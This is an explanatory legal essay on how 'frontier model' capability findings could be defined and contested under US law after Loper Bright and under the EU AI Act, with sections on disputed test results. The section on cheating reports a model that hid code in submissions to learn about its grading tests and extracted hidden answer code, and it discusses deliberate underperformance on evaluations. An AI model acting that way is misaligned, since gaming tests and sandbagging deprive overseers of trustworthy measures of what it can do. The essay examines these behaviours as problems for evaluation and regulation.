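A legislature can put a number in the statute, describe a capability in words, or tell an agency to define the term. A number such as 10^26 training operations leaves the least to argue about. The parties might dispute whether some preparatory computation counts as training, but once they settle that, they only have to count. However, a number becomes outdated, and if Congress writes it into a statute, only Congress can change it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that American export controls in the 1990s defined a "supercomputer" by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and officials had to raise it repeatedly until the measure itself became obsolete.

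A capability described in words should last longer, but after *Loper Bright* the agency can no longer count on winning arguments over what the words mean. The same paper gives the example of a 2010 Energy Department rule on "small electric motors". The department applied the term to motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the rule under *Chevron*. Today, a court would choose the better of the two readings unless it found that Congress had implicitly left the definition to the department.

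The paper describes a similar difficulty with a 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The draft covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, a regulator would want to publish a lower compute threshold each year. If a federal statute used the same wording, developers could argue that it did not authorise the agency to do so.

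Congress can avoid most of this by expressly giving the agency power to define the term, which *Loper Bright* allows. A judge would still check that the definition stayed within that power. The final version of SB 1047, for example, would have let a state agency change the computing threshold but not replace computing power with another measure. Changing the threshold would have helped little if a breakthrough had made computing power a poor guide to capability.

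A very broad power brings constitutional problems. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, but several justices want a stricter test. The major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic and political significance. A statute that merely let an agency regulate "advanced AI as it sees fit" would be at risk under both. A safer one would set the general standard itself and give the agency the details:

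> The Director shall define "material human assistance" by rule, taking into account whether the assistance supplied a step the model had failed to complete. The Director's determination that a model meets the threshold, including the application of that definition to test results, is conclusive if supported by substantial evidence.

The second sentence borrows from the immigration statute and would make the 30 disputed runs much easier for the agency to defend. A legislature that trusted the agency less could instead have judges decide afresh how the definition applies. The legislature should state which it wants, because the general law on mixed questions is unsettled. But if it leaves the definition to a rule, developers will probably challenge the rule first.

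### Craig's count

Agencies struggled to defend new rules in court in the first months after *Loper Bright*. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, examined decisions that cited the case between 28 June and 27 December 2024. In direct challenges to new rules, federal courts blocked, cancelled or sent back the rule in 31 decisions and fully upheld it in six, so agencies lost 83.8% of the time. (Her table lists only three such wins for agencies, so the exact percentage is uncertain.) Courts were much more favorable to agency orders, upholding 54 and finding 22 partly or wholly invalid, a success rate of 71%. Across all cases except criminal and prisoner cases, the government won 62.8% of the time.

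These figures do not show that *Loper Bright* caused the losses, and Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway. The 31 decisions concern fewer than 31 rules because several courts reviewed the same ones, including a rule that extended a ban on sex discrimination in schools to gender identity. The count also leaves out cases in which judges did not mention *Loper Bright*, and it covers only six months.

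The difference between rules and orders may still matter for AI. Craig found that courts treated the dispute as one about the agency's basic authority 18 times when reviewing new rules but only five times when reviewing orders. She suggests that orders usually involve the daily running of a statute, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction. A finding about a single model might therefore fare better in court than a general rule on how to test models. But an order halting a frontier training run would hardly be routine, and a judge might well be as suspicious of it as of a new rule.

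Craig's cases also suggest that judges can reach the same results as before *Loper Bright* by different reasoning. In 2003 the FCC decided that people could register mobile phones on the national Do Not Call list as "residential" subscribers. Within three months of *Loper Bright*, district judges in New York, California and Ohio had to decide whether the statute allowed this. The New York judge interpreted it independently, while the other two relied partly on the FCC's experience and the power Congress had given it. All three accepted that mobile phone users could qualify. Craig suspects that courts were reluctant to upset an arrangement people had relied on for two decades. A new AI agency would have no such history to support its decisions.

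### Does Loper Bright cripple AI regulation?

Justice Kagan warned in her dissent that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding, among other things, which rules constrain the development of AI. Many commentators agreed, and some called Loper Bright a judicial power grab. Technical terms in an AI statute will often be ambiguous, and judges know less about language models than an expert agency should.

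*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that the warning is somewhat overstated, because Congress can still authorise an agency to define terms. Desai goes further and reads *Loper Bright* mainly as a statement of principle about the independence of courts. In his view, judges who respect an agency's expertise can still defer to it by finding that Congress delegated the decision, or by calling the agency's reading persuasive. He adds that most American states already had no equivalent of *Chevron* and still regulate.

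The reply is convincing for a statute that Congress writes with *Loper Bright* in mind. It is much less convincing while Congress has passed no AI law and agencies must stretch older statutes to cover AI. President Biden, for instance, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose reporting duties on developers. Craig thinks *Loper Bright* may have its strongest effect on attempts to apply twentieth-century statutes to new problems. Agencies may also regulate more cautiously to avoid being sued, which a count of court decisions would not show.

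Without *Chevron*, even a good AI statute would be less flexible. Suppose Congress passes the statute in the running example, and a court holds that "human assistance" means help from a person during the run. A few years later, developers build models that succeed only when people have written long libraries of instructions for them beforehand. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have adopted a new reading if the court had merely found its old one reasonable. Now the court's reading stands unless a higher court or Congress changes it, or the statute let the agency define the phrase.

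The loss of deference can also work against developers. If an agency interpreted "assistance" so that almost no model could meet the threshold, *Chevron* might have protected that lenient reading from a challenge by a state or a rival company. Under *Loper Bright*, a challenger with standing can ask a judge to reject it.

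## Contesting a designation in the European Union, 2023 to 2026

The European Union already has the kind of procedure that Congress has not yet enacted. Its AI Act classifies some general-purpose AI models (models able to perform a wide range of tasks) as posing "systemic risk". Providers, the companies that put these models on the European market, must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The classification is milder than the finding in the running example because it does not stop anyone from training a larger model. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or ask them to withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

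### The presumption and the duty to notify

Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The consolidated texts in the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* show that the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed other parts of the act, changed neither this rule nor the procedure for contesting it.

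A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins. It may therefore have to argue its case before the model exists, using forecasts from smaller models.

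### Arguing for an exception

The provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Under the guidelines, providers can submit actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The further the training run exceeded 10^25 operations, the harder the argument is to make.

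Suppose the developer in the running example used 2 × 10^25 operations and submits a result of 42%. The act sets no passing score, so the Commission would have to compare that result with the most advanced models' scores on the same tasks. The developer has a real argument against the presumption if those models score 85%, but its evidence supports the presumption if they score 45%.

A provider can also concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it is harmless. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for this argument, because it considers that the risk remains and the provider still has to manage it. Strong safeguards might spare a developer an order under the FRONTIER Act bill, but they would not exempt it from the European duties.

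The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send a draft decision, let the provider reply and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The APA guarantees much less to the target of an informal order. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change or the evidence proves misleading.

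### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In an alert, the panel must give reasons for suspecting a concrete, identifiable, Union-wide risk. A provider that fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold risks both designation and a fine.

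Annex XIII to the act sets out the criteria for equivalence. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output. Other criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the annex, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A designation may therefore rest partly on a model's popularity, not only on its capabilities.

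The annex does not rank or weight these criteria, so no single score would be enough to clear a model. The Commission may specify them further, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports, citing an internal document, that the Commission had made this a low priority for the year.

A provider designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. It must offer "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. Being overtaken by other developers' models would presumably qualify. A scoring mistake in the original tests might not, because it predates the designation. The provider would then have to challenge the mistake in court, where the deadline passes long before the six months are up. Article 52 gives no express right to reassessment to a provider whose model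 met the computing threshold and whose arguments against classification failed.

As of early October 2026, there was no reliable public report of a designation or of a provider's attempt to rebut the presumption. The Commission did not seem to have published its required list of systemic-risk models either. Providers have been talking privately with the AI Office since 2025, so some may have argued for an exception without announcing it. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about safety and independent testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

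### Going to court in Luxembourg

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a provider ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation. The provider could probably also challenge a decision rejecting its arguments for an exception, since that decision settles which duties apply. But a provider that notifies its model without making such arguments may have no decision to challenge, because the law classifies the model automatically.

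The deadline for challenging a decision is two months from notification, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. In *TWD* (1994), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a company that could plainly have challenged a Commission decision in time could not dispute its validity later in a national court. In the United States, a developer might still be able to contest a determination when the government sues for a penalty, as *McLaughlin* allowed on questions of law.

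Suing does not suspend the decision. The president of the court can suspend it if the company has a plausible case, would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and has interests that outweigh the public's. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable, because money can usually make up for it later.

The judges interpret the law for themselves but overturn a complex technical assessment only for a "manifest error". Even under this standard, they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion, as the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a dispute over a packaging merger. A provider could therefore challenge a badly run capability test as inaccurate, unreliable or inconsistent. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of a form of titanium dioxide as a suspected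 carcinogen because of an error in assessing a key study.

An older case, *Technische Universität München* (1991), may be even more useful to AI providers. A Munich university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused because an expert group had advised that a European instrument was equivalent. The Court of Justice held the decision invalid. Nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the chemistry, biology and geography for which the university needed the microscope. The university had also had no chance to explain its needs to them, and the Commission had given poor reasons. The court reasoned that procedural safeguards matter more where an institution has wide discretion. "Equivalent" is also the central word in the AI Act's designation power, so a provider could ask whether the people who compared its model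 with the leading ones were qualified to do so.

The judges have much greater power over fines. They can reconsider the whole penalty and cancel, reduce or increase it, so a provider that appeals could end up paying more. They would decide without a jury, since Europe has no counterpart to the jury right in *Jarkesy*.

### ByteDance and the numerical presumption

The closest precedent comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Like the AI Act, the DMA presumes that companies meeting numerical thresholds qualify for designation, but lets them argue that they are exceptions. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper.

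ByteDance met the tests for numbers of users. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, it was the only gatekeeper without €7.5 billion in EU revenue, and it met the financial test because its worldwide market value exceeded €75 billion. ByteDance sued in November 2023 and asked the General Court to suspend its duties during the case because it feared that compliance would expose confidential information about how TikTok profiles its users. The court's president refused in February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown that there was a real risk of disclosure or that disclosure would cause serious and irreparable harm.

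ByteDance argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China and that its European revenue was small. According to a Wolters Kluwer competition-law blog, it also said that it had no "ecosystem" of linked services to lock users in, and that many of its users also used rival networks. ByteDance described TikTok as a challenger to the established platforms.

The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued. It held that ByteDance's high market value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed that the company could make money from those users. It gave little weight to the lack of an ecosystem because TikTok had grown within a few years to half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had since consolidated its position, even after competitors launched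 Reels and Shorts.

Much of ByteDance's evidence was probably true, but it failed because it did not contradict the presumption that TikTok was important in Europe. An AI provider could make the same mistake by showing that it had used half its computing power on failed experiments, or that its model earns little, since neither fact establishes what the model can do. Direct comparisons with the leading models would be much better evidence.

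The court also approved the strict standard of proof, which requires the company to show with a high degree of plausibility that the presumption does not hold. The Commission had made mistakes in handling ByteDance's arguments, but they did not change the result (Lawyers Week, citing the court's press release). ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which has held a hearing (Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*). That court's reading of the DMA will matter for AI because the AI Act copies the DMA's phrase "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and its word "exceptionally".

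Rebuttals can succeed. In the same round of decisions in 2023, the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways for businesses, although all three met the thresholds.

### Zalando and Amazon

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform cannot avoid these duties by proving it is harmless, so a company can dispute only its user count, as the German fashion retailer Zalando did, or the law itself, as Amazon did.

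Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and the DSA regulates only the second activity. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, while Zalando counted 30 million because it left out people it considered exposed only to its own goods (Law Society of Ireland's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* (2025)). In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million, because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen other sellers' listings. Zalando said it would appeal, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2025).

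An AI provider might say that its training run used only 0.8 × 10^25 operations and that the rest of its computation went on unrelated experiments. The ruling suggests that the Commission could probably count everything if the provider's logs cannot separate the two. Good records would therefore help the provider more than an estimate made afterwards.

Amazon argued that online shops do not pose the systemic risks that the DSA addresses, and that the rules violated its freedom to do business, its property rights and other fundamental rights. The General Court rejected these arguments in November 2025, holding that the legislature had wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that marketplaces of this size might spread illegal goods or harm consumers on a large scale. A provider that challenged the 10^25 threshold as a poor measure of capability would also have to overcome the legislature's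 wide discretion. Its argument would be weaker than Amazon's in one respect, because the AI Act lets a company prove that the threshold is a poor measure in its own case.

In September 2023 the president of the General Court granted Amazon a partial suspension, which temporarily excused it from publishing a searchable archive of its advertisements. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the new law without years of delay. An AI provider that proved irreparable harm could lose for the same reason, especially if the duty it wanted suspended was a safety test.

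Platforms won one notable case in September 2025, when the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the DSA. The Commission had set its method of counting users in the individual fee decisions, but the law required a delegated act, a form of general legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The AI Act likewise provides for delegated acts to change the computing threshold or add benchmarks. If the Commission introduced a new benchmark in a letter to one provider and treated it as decisive, the provider could cite this ruling. The Commission would answer that Annex XIII already lets it consider benchmark results.

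### When the Commission does not act

Article 265 of the same treaty allows a suit against an EU institution that has wrongly failed to act. The applicant must first call on the institution to act and wait two months. If the Commission replies within that time, even with a refusal, its failure to act has usually ended, and the applicant can at most ask the court to annul the refusal.

This would help a provider whose request for reassessment the Commission ignored, because the Commission must take such a request into account. Researchers who want the Commission to designate someone else's model would gain little, because under the act the Commission "may" designate a model but has no duty to do so. Private applicants must also show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which can be harder than showing standing in the United States. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from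 several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them, and the Court of Justice refused to hear the case because climate change affects everyone in some way. Applicants who relied on a danger from AI that threatened everyone would face the same obstacle.

Member states can sue more easily because they do not have to show any injury. France or Poland could challenge a refusal to designate a model without evidence of harm like the lost coastline that Massachusetts had to show in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Either country would still have to show that the refusal was unlawful.

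### Who has to prove what

In both systems, a developer that reaches court must show more than that its own test was slightly better. The systems differ more before court, in which side must produce the evidence, and any gap in the evidence counts against that side. In the running example, the American agency must produce evidence that the model meets the threshold. In Europe, the provider must produce the evidence if the model is above 10^25 operations. If the tests are inconclusive, an American agency might have no basis for a finding, while the Commission could let the presumption stand.

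Below the threshold, the Commission cannot rely on a presumption and must explain why the model is equivalent to the leading ones. The American state laws are harsher than the AI Act in another respect, because a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations cannot avoid them by proving that the model is weak.

Putting the burden of proof on the provider makes sense because it knows its model better than any regulator does. But the European standard is relative, and a provider knows much less about its competitors' models. Their best results may be in confidential notifications to the Commission, which the provider's right of access to the file might not cover. The provider would then have to prove that its model is less capable than the most advanced models without fully knowing what those models can do, and a European court would face its own version of the dispute over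 secret evidence.

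## Disputed test results as grounds to overturn a finding, 2025 and 2026

On either side of the Atlantic, a developer's main evidence against a finding will usually be its own test. In the running example, the agency recorded 112 successes in 200 runs and the developer recorded 84. Different elicitation could explain the whole gap of 14 percentage points, since it changed a score by much more than that in published tests from 2026. No court has ruled on such a difference, so the closest precedents come from disputes about truck drivers, amateur radio and power stations.

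### The software around the model

ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle tests for AI, has measured one of these effects directly. Its ARC-AGI-3 test is a set of simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. A program called a harness shows the model the game's state and sends the model's moves to the game.

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness made its models look weak. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

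ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that used memory features OpenAI had designed for its models. The standard-harness score fell as low as 17.5% when the testers changed how much the model reasoned before moving, while the score with OpenAI's memory features stayed above 96% even with the reasoning setting at "none".

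Both of the two best scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other harness to see how well a model does with its provider's own features. But people can easily confuse the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had repeated it. The same mistake could lead the European Commission to misclassify a model, because the AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones.

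### Other choices that move a score

Test results also depend on the number of attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and each run were independent, a model with a 42% chance of success per run would complete about 93% of the tasks at least once in five tries. Fine-tuning a model before the test can reveal a skill that prompting does not reveal, but it can also teach the model something new, in which case the testers are measuring a slightly different model.

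A model may also refuse a task for safety reasons. If testers score a refusal as a failure, they learn about the model's safeguards but little about its ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one for its evaluation, presumably to avoid this problem.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. That doesn't show that the model held anything back, but a model that recognises a test could hold back, and a low score would then be weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

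The developer may also change the system after the test. A new memory feature can greatly change the results without further training, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. A developer that repeats the agency's test three months later may therefore be testing a different system.

### When the model cheats

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The threshold in the running example is close to a time horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours.

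METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its usual harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data on several long tasks, so the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values the data can support) ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. A 40-hour threshold falls between the first estimate and the other two. On the first scoring method, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and less well than its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6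 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

All three methods have defects. A model that steals an answer has not done the week's work, so counting the theft as a success overstates its research skill. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly. Under a statute about hacking, the theft might itself be evidence of the capability. The best remedy is to close the loophole, state the rules more clearly and run the task again. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

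METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. An agency could reason the same way, but under *Chenery* it would have to give those reasons in its decision.

Uncertainty can be large even when cheating is not the main problem. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

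### Faulty and leaked tasks

A task may also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI helped select the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved. The company found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one test required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.

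Those flaws make models look weaker than they are, but OpenAI also found a problem that makes them look stronger. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, which indicates that the models had seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI's model often failed, not the whole benchmark. An audit of failures will mostly find faults that hide a capability. A developer contesting a positive finding would instead have an incentive to look for faults only among the tasks its model passed. The agency should therefore check both kinds of task with equal care.

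OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, counted 200 broken tasks, while a panel of software engineers counted 249. The two reviews differed most over tests too lax to catch an incomplete solution. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

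If 30% of the tasks in the running example were faulty, the agency would have to discard 12 tasks and 60 runs. The model's score would fall to 44% if it had succeeded in 50 of those runs, but rise to 66% if it had succeeded in only 20. A judge therefore cannot determine which side the faults favour from an estimate of how many tasks are faulty.

### What 40 tasks can prove

Chance adds more uncertainty. If the 200 runs were independent, the standard error of the agency's 56% score would be √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors on either side, would run from 49% to 63%. The developer's interval would run from 35% to 49%.

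But the runs are not independent, because the agency ran each of 40 tasks five times. A model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so repeating a task adds less information than running a new one. Statisticians can allow for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (5 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. It ranges from 0 if the runs are unrelated to 1 if they always have the same result.

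| Correlation between runs at one task | Agency's interval | Developer's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% to 63% | 35% to 49% |
| 0.5 | 44% to 68% | 30% to 54% |
| Close to 1 | 41% to 71% | 27% to 57% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs contain about as much information as 67 independent ones. Both intervals then include 50%, so neither test alone establishes whether the model can complete half of all such tasks. The formula also assumes that the 40 tasks are a random sample of week-long research work, which they probably aren't, because testers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score.

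The gap between the teams almost certainly comes from elicitation, meaning the prompts and tools each team used, rather than from chance. Both teams used the same 40 tasks, so an unrepresentative choice of tasks would affect both. If their prompts and tools were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 28 successes less than once in a hundred comparisons. The parties are therefore disputing which kind of elicitation the statute calls for.

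The developer would still point out that the agency's interval includes 50%. That alone would probably not overturn the finding, since 56% remains the agency's best estimate and the agency does not have to prove its case beyond doubt. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a securities case about a cold remedy that might cause loss of smell, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that reports of harm matter to investors only if statistically significant. The developer would have a better objection if the agency had treated the 200 runs as independent without explaining why.

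### Undisclosed and unexplained methods

An unexplained step of that kind helped decide *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, in which Garland (2007) reviewed a rule that let truck drivers drive for 11 hours a day. The agency had justified the eleventh hour with a model of crash risk. In its data, fatigue played a part in 4.4% of fatal truck crashes in the tenth hour and 9.6% in the eleventh.

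The agency fitted a smooth curve to these figures. It had a single figure for all crashes after 13 or more hours, and it plotted that figure at hour 17. This lowered the curve at hour 11, so the estimated risk in the eleventh hour was only 30% higher than in the tenth.

The court faulted the agency for disclosing the method only with the final rule, too late for anyone to comment, and for never explaining why it chose hour 17. The agency's lawyer told the judges that the drivers in those crashes had been driving for about 17 hours on average, but the court could not accept a reason that the agency itself had not given. The court did not decide whether the statistical method was sound, and the D.C. Circuit later described the decision as resting on "two technical shortcomings".

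An AI agency would make a similar mistake if it counted cheating as success without explaining why, even if it had a good reason.

*American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (Rogers, Tatel and Kavanaugh, 2008) concerned an FCC rule that allowed companies to send broadband over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would cause interference. The FCC relied on five field studies by its own engineers but released them only after it had made the rule, with passages blacked out. One visible heading referred to new information "Arguing for Caution". The majority held that the FCC could not rely on the parts of a study that it liked and hide parts that might contradict them.

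Three British studies suggested that the signal faded more slowly with distance than the FCC assumed. The FCC replied in one sentence that nobody had submitted convincing new information. The majority also sent this issue back, because the reply did not show that the FCC had considered the studies. Judge Kavanaugh disagreed on this point because he thought the evidence conflicted and that a short explanation can still be a reasoned one.

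The developer's 84 successes would have the same role as the British studies, provided the developer submitted them in time. An agency that replied only that it found them "unpersuasive" would run a serious risk of having its finding overturned. The finding would be much easier to defend if the agency wrote that the developer's harness had deleted the model's reasoning after every step, or that the developer's tests used a tenth of the computing budget that customers use.

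Both precedents concerned rules, for which the APA requires public comment, so a developer facing an order about one model would probably have to rely on due process or the AI statute to see the agency's method beforehand. Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, doubted that agencies have to disclose their studies even for rules, because the APA does not say so. Judge Tatel's separate opinion would help the developer more, because it relied on the requirement that courts review "the whole record", which also applies to orders. Under his reasoning, an agency that relied on 200 logs could not give the court only the 112 successes.

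The developer must also show that secrecy harmed its case. It must show that it could have mounted a credible challenge, but it need not prove that the agency would have changed its mind. A competent rerun of the test with a different result should usually be enough.

Winning in court may not bring quick disclosure. The court sent the broadband rule back without cancelling it. According to ARRL, the amateur radio group that won the case, the FCC had still done "literally nothing" about the full studies almost a year later. ARRL obtained the studies in April 2009 through a freedom-of-information request, and one showed that a broadband system had exceeded the legal limits.

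### A test with little relation to the real world

A developer could also argue that the agency's test doesn't measure the capability in the statute. ELR's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2001) summarises a decision on pollution limits for power plants and other industrial sites. The EPA had used a computer model's growth rates for 2001 to 2010 to estimate how much more heavily the plants would run between 1996 and 2007. The D.C. Circuit sent the figures back to the agency because they significantly underestimated growth in some states and the EPA hadn't adequately explained its choice.

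The EPA explained itself more fully and won the next round of litigation, in an opinion by Sentelle (2004). According to headnotes by the publisher, Thomson/West, courts routinely defer to agencies' models, but the assumptions must have "a rational relationship to the real world". The court accepted growth data from a period that only overlapped with the one in question, because the EPA had now reasonably explained why it used them.

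An AI agency would face this objection if experience contradicted its test. For example, companies that have used the model for six months might report that it rarely finishes a week-long project alone. The agency could still rely on its 56% result if it explained why the reports differed, say because those companies used a cheaper version with less reasoning time. If the agency ignored the reports, the developer could cite *Appalachian Power*. The developer would have an even simpler objection if skilled people needed only a day for most of the 40 tasks.

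### Why disagreement is not enough

A developer usually cannot overturn a finding just by presenting an expert who prefers its testing method. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), government biologists and soil scientists had produced evidence that cast doubt on the Army Corps of Engineers' view of a dam's effects. The Supreme Court unanimously held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive.

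If disagreement over test results were enough to overturn a capability finding, hardly any finding would survive review. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro worked from the same flagged problems and still differed by 49 tasks, though neither was plainly incompetent. A court that overturned findings over such differences would be choosing between methods, which is the agency's job.

The developer has to point to a specific fault, such as the agency's tools including a working solution to task 14, which a judge can check against the log. Saying that its own experts would have allowed fewer tools only expresses a difference of opinion. An objection that the agency never answered is stronger still, because the judge does not need to decide which expert is right.

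### How hard should the testers try?

The agency in the running example would defend its stronger elicitation by pointing to the word "can" in the statute. A failed test may show only that the prompt was poor. Customers and anyone who steals the model will look for the best settings, and they will have more time than the testers did. A regulator that saw only Astra's score on the standard harness would have badly underestimated what the model could do with its provider's own software.

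The developer would reply that elicitation has no natural limit. With enough custom tools, the testers may supply much of the skill themselves. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code, and cautioned that the results reflected the model and its tools combined. A developer cannot plan a training run if its legal duties depend on how ingenious the agency's staff are. Testers who know one company's models well may also get higher scores from them than from a rival's.

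Courts sometimes accept the argument that an agency gave too little warning. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair notice of a stricter policy. A developer could cite that case against a fine, but it would help less against a halt on training, which is meant to prevent harm rather than punish.

A judge would decide without deference to the agency whether "can complete" refers to the model as the developer sells it or to the model with the best available elicitation, because this is a question of law. In the running example, "can" favours the agency, but "without material human assistance" limits how much the testers may build by hand. President Biden's 2023 executive order was clearer because it expressly covered easily modified models.

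The record may also include a developer's own marketing. OpenAI advertised Astra with the 99.9% score, and in its July article it recommended running evaluations with the settings that "best match real-world use". After publishing such statements, a company would find it hard to argue in court that only a minimal harness is fair.

The argument for strong elicitation is better where a statute aims to prevent a catastrophe, because a missed capability may cause harm that no later test can undo. The fairness objection applies mainly to testing effort that was not announced beforehand. An agency could meet much of that objection by publishing limits on tools, computing power and staff time in advance and applying them to every developer. A sensible starting point would be what a competent customer could do with publicly available tools.

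### The record an agency should keep

Before the first run, the agency should decide on the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the budget, and how it will treat cheating and refusals, and write down its reasons. The developer would then find it harder to argue that the agency picked whichever method gave the result it wanted.

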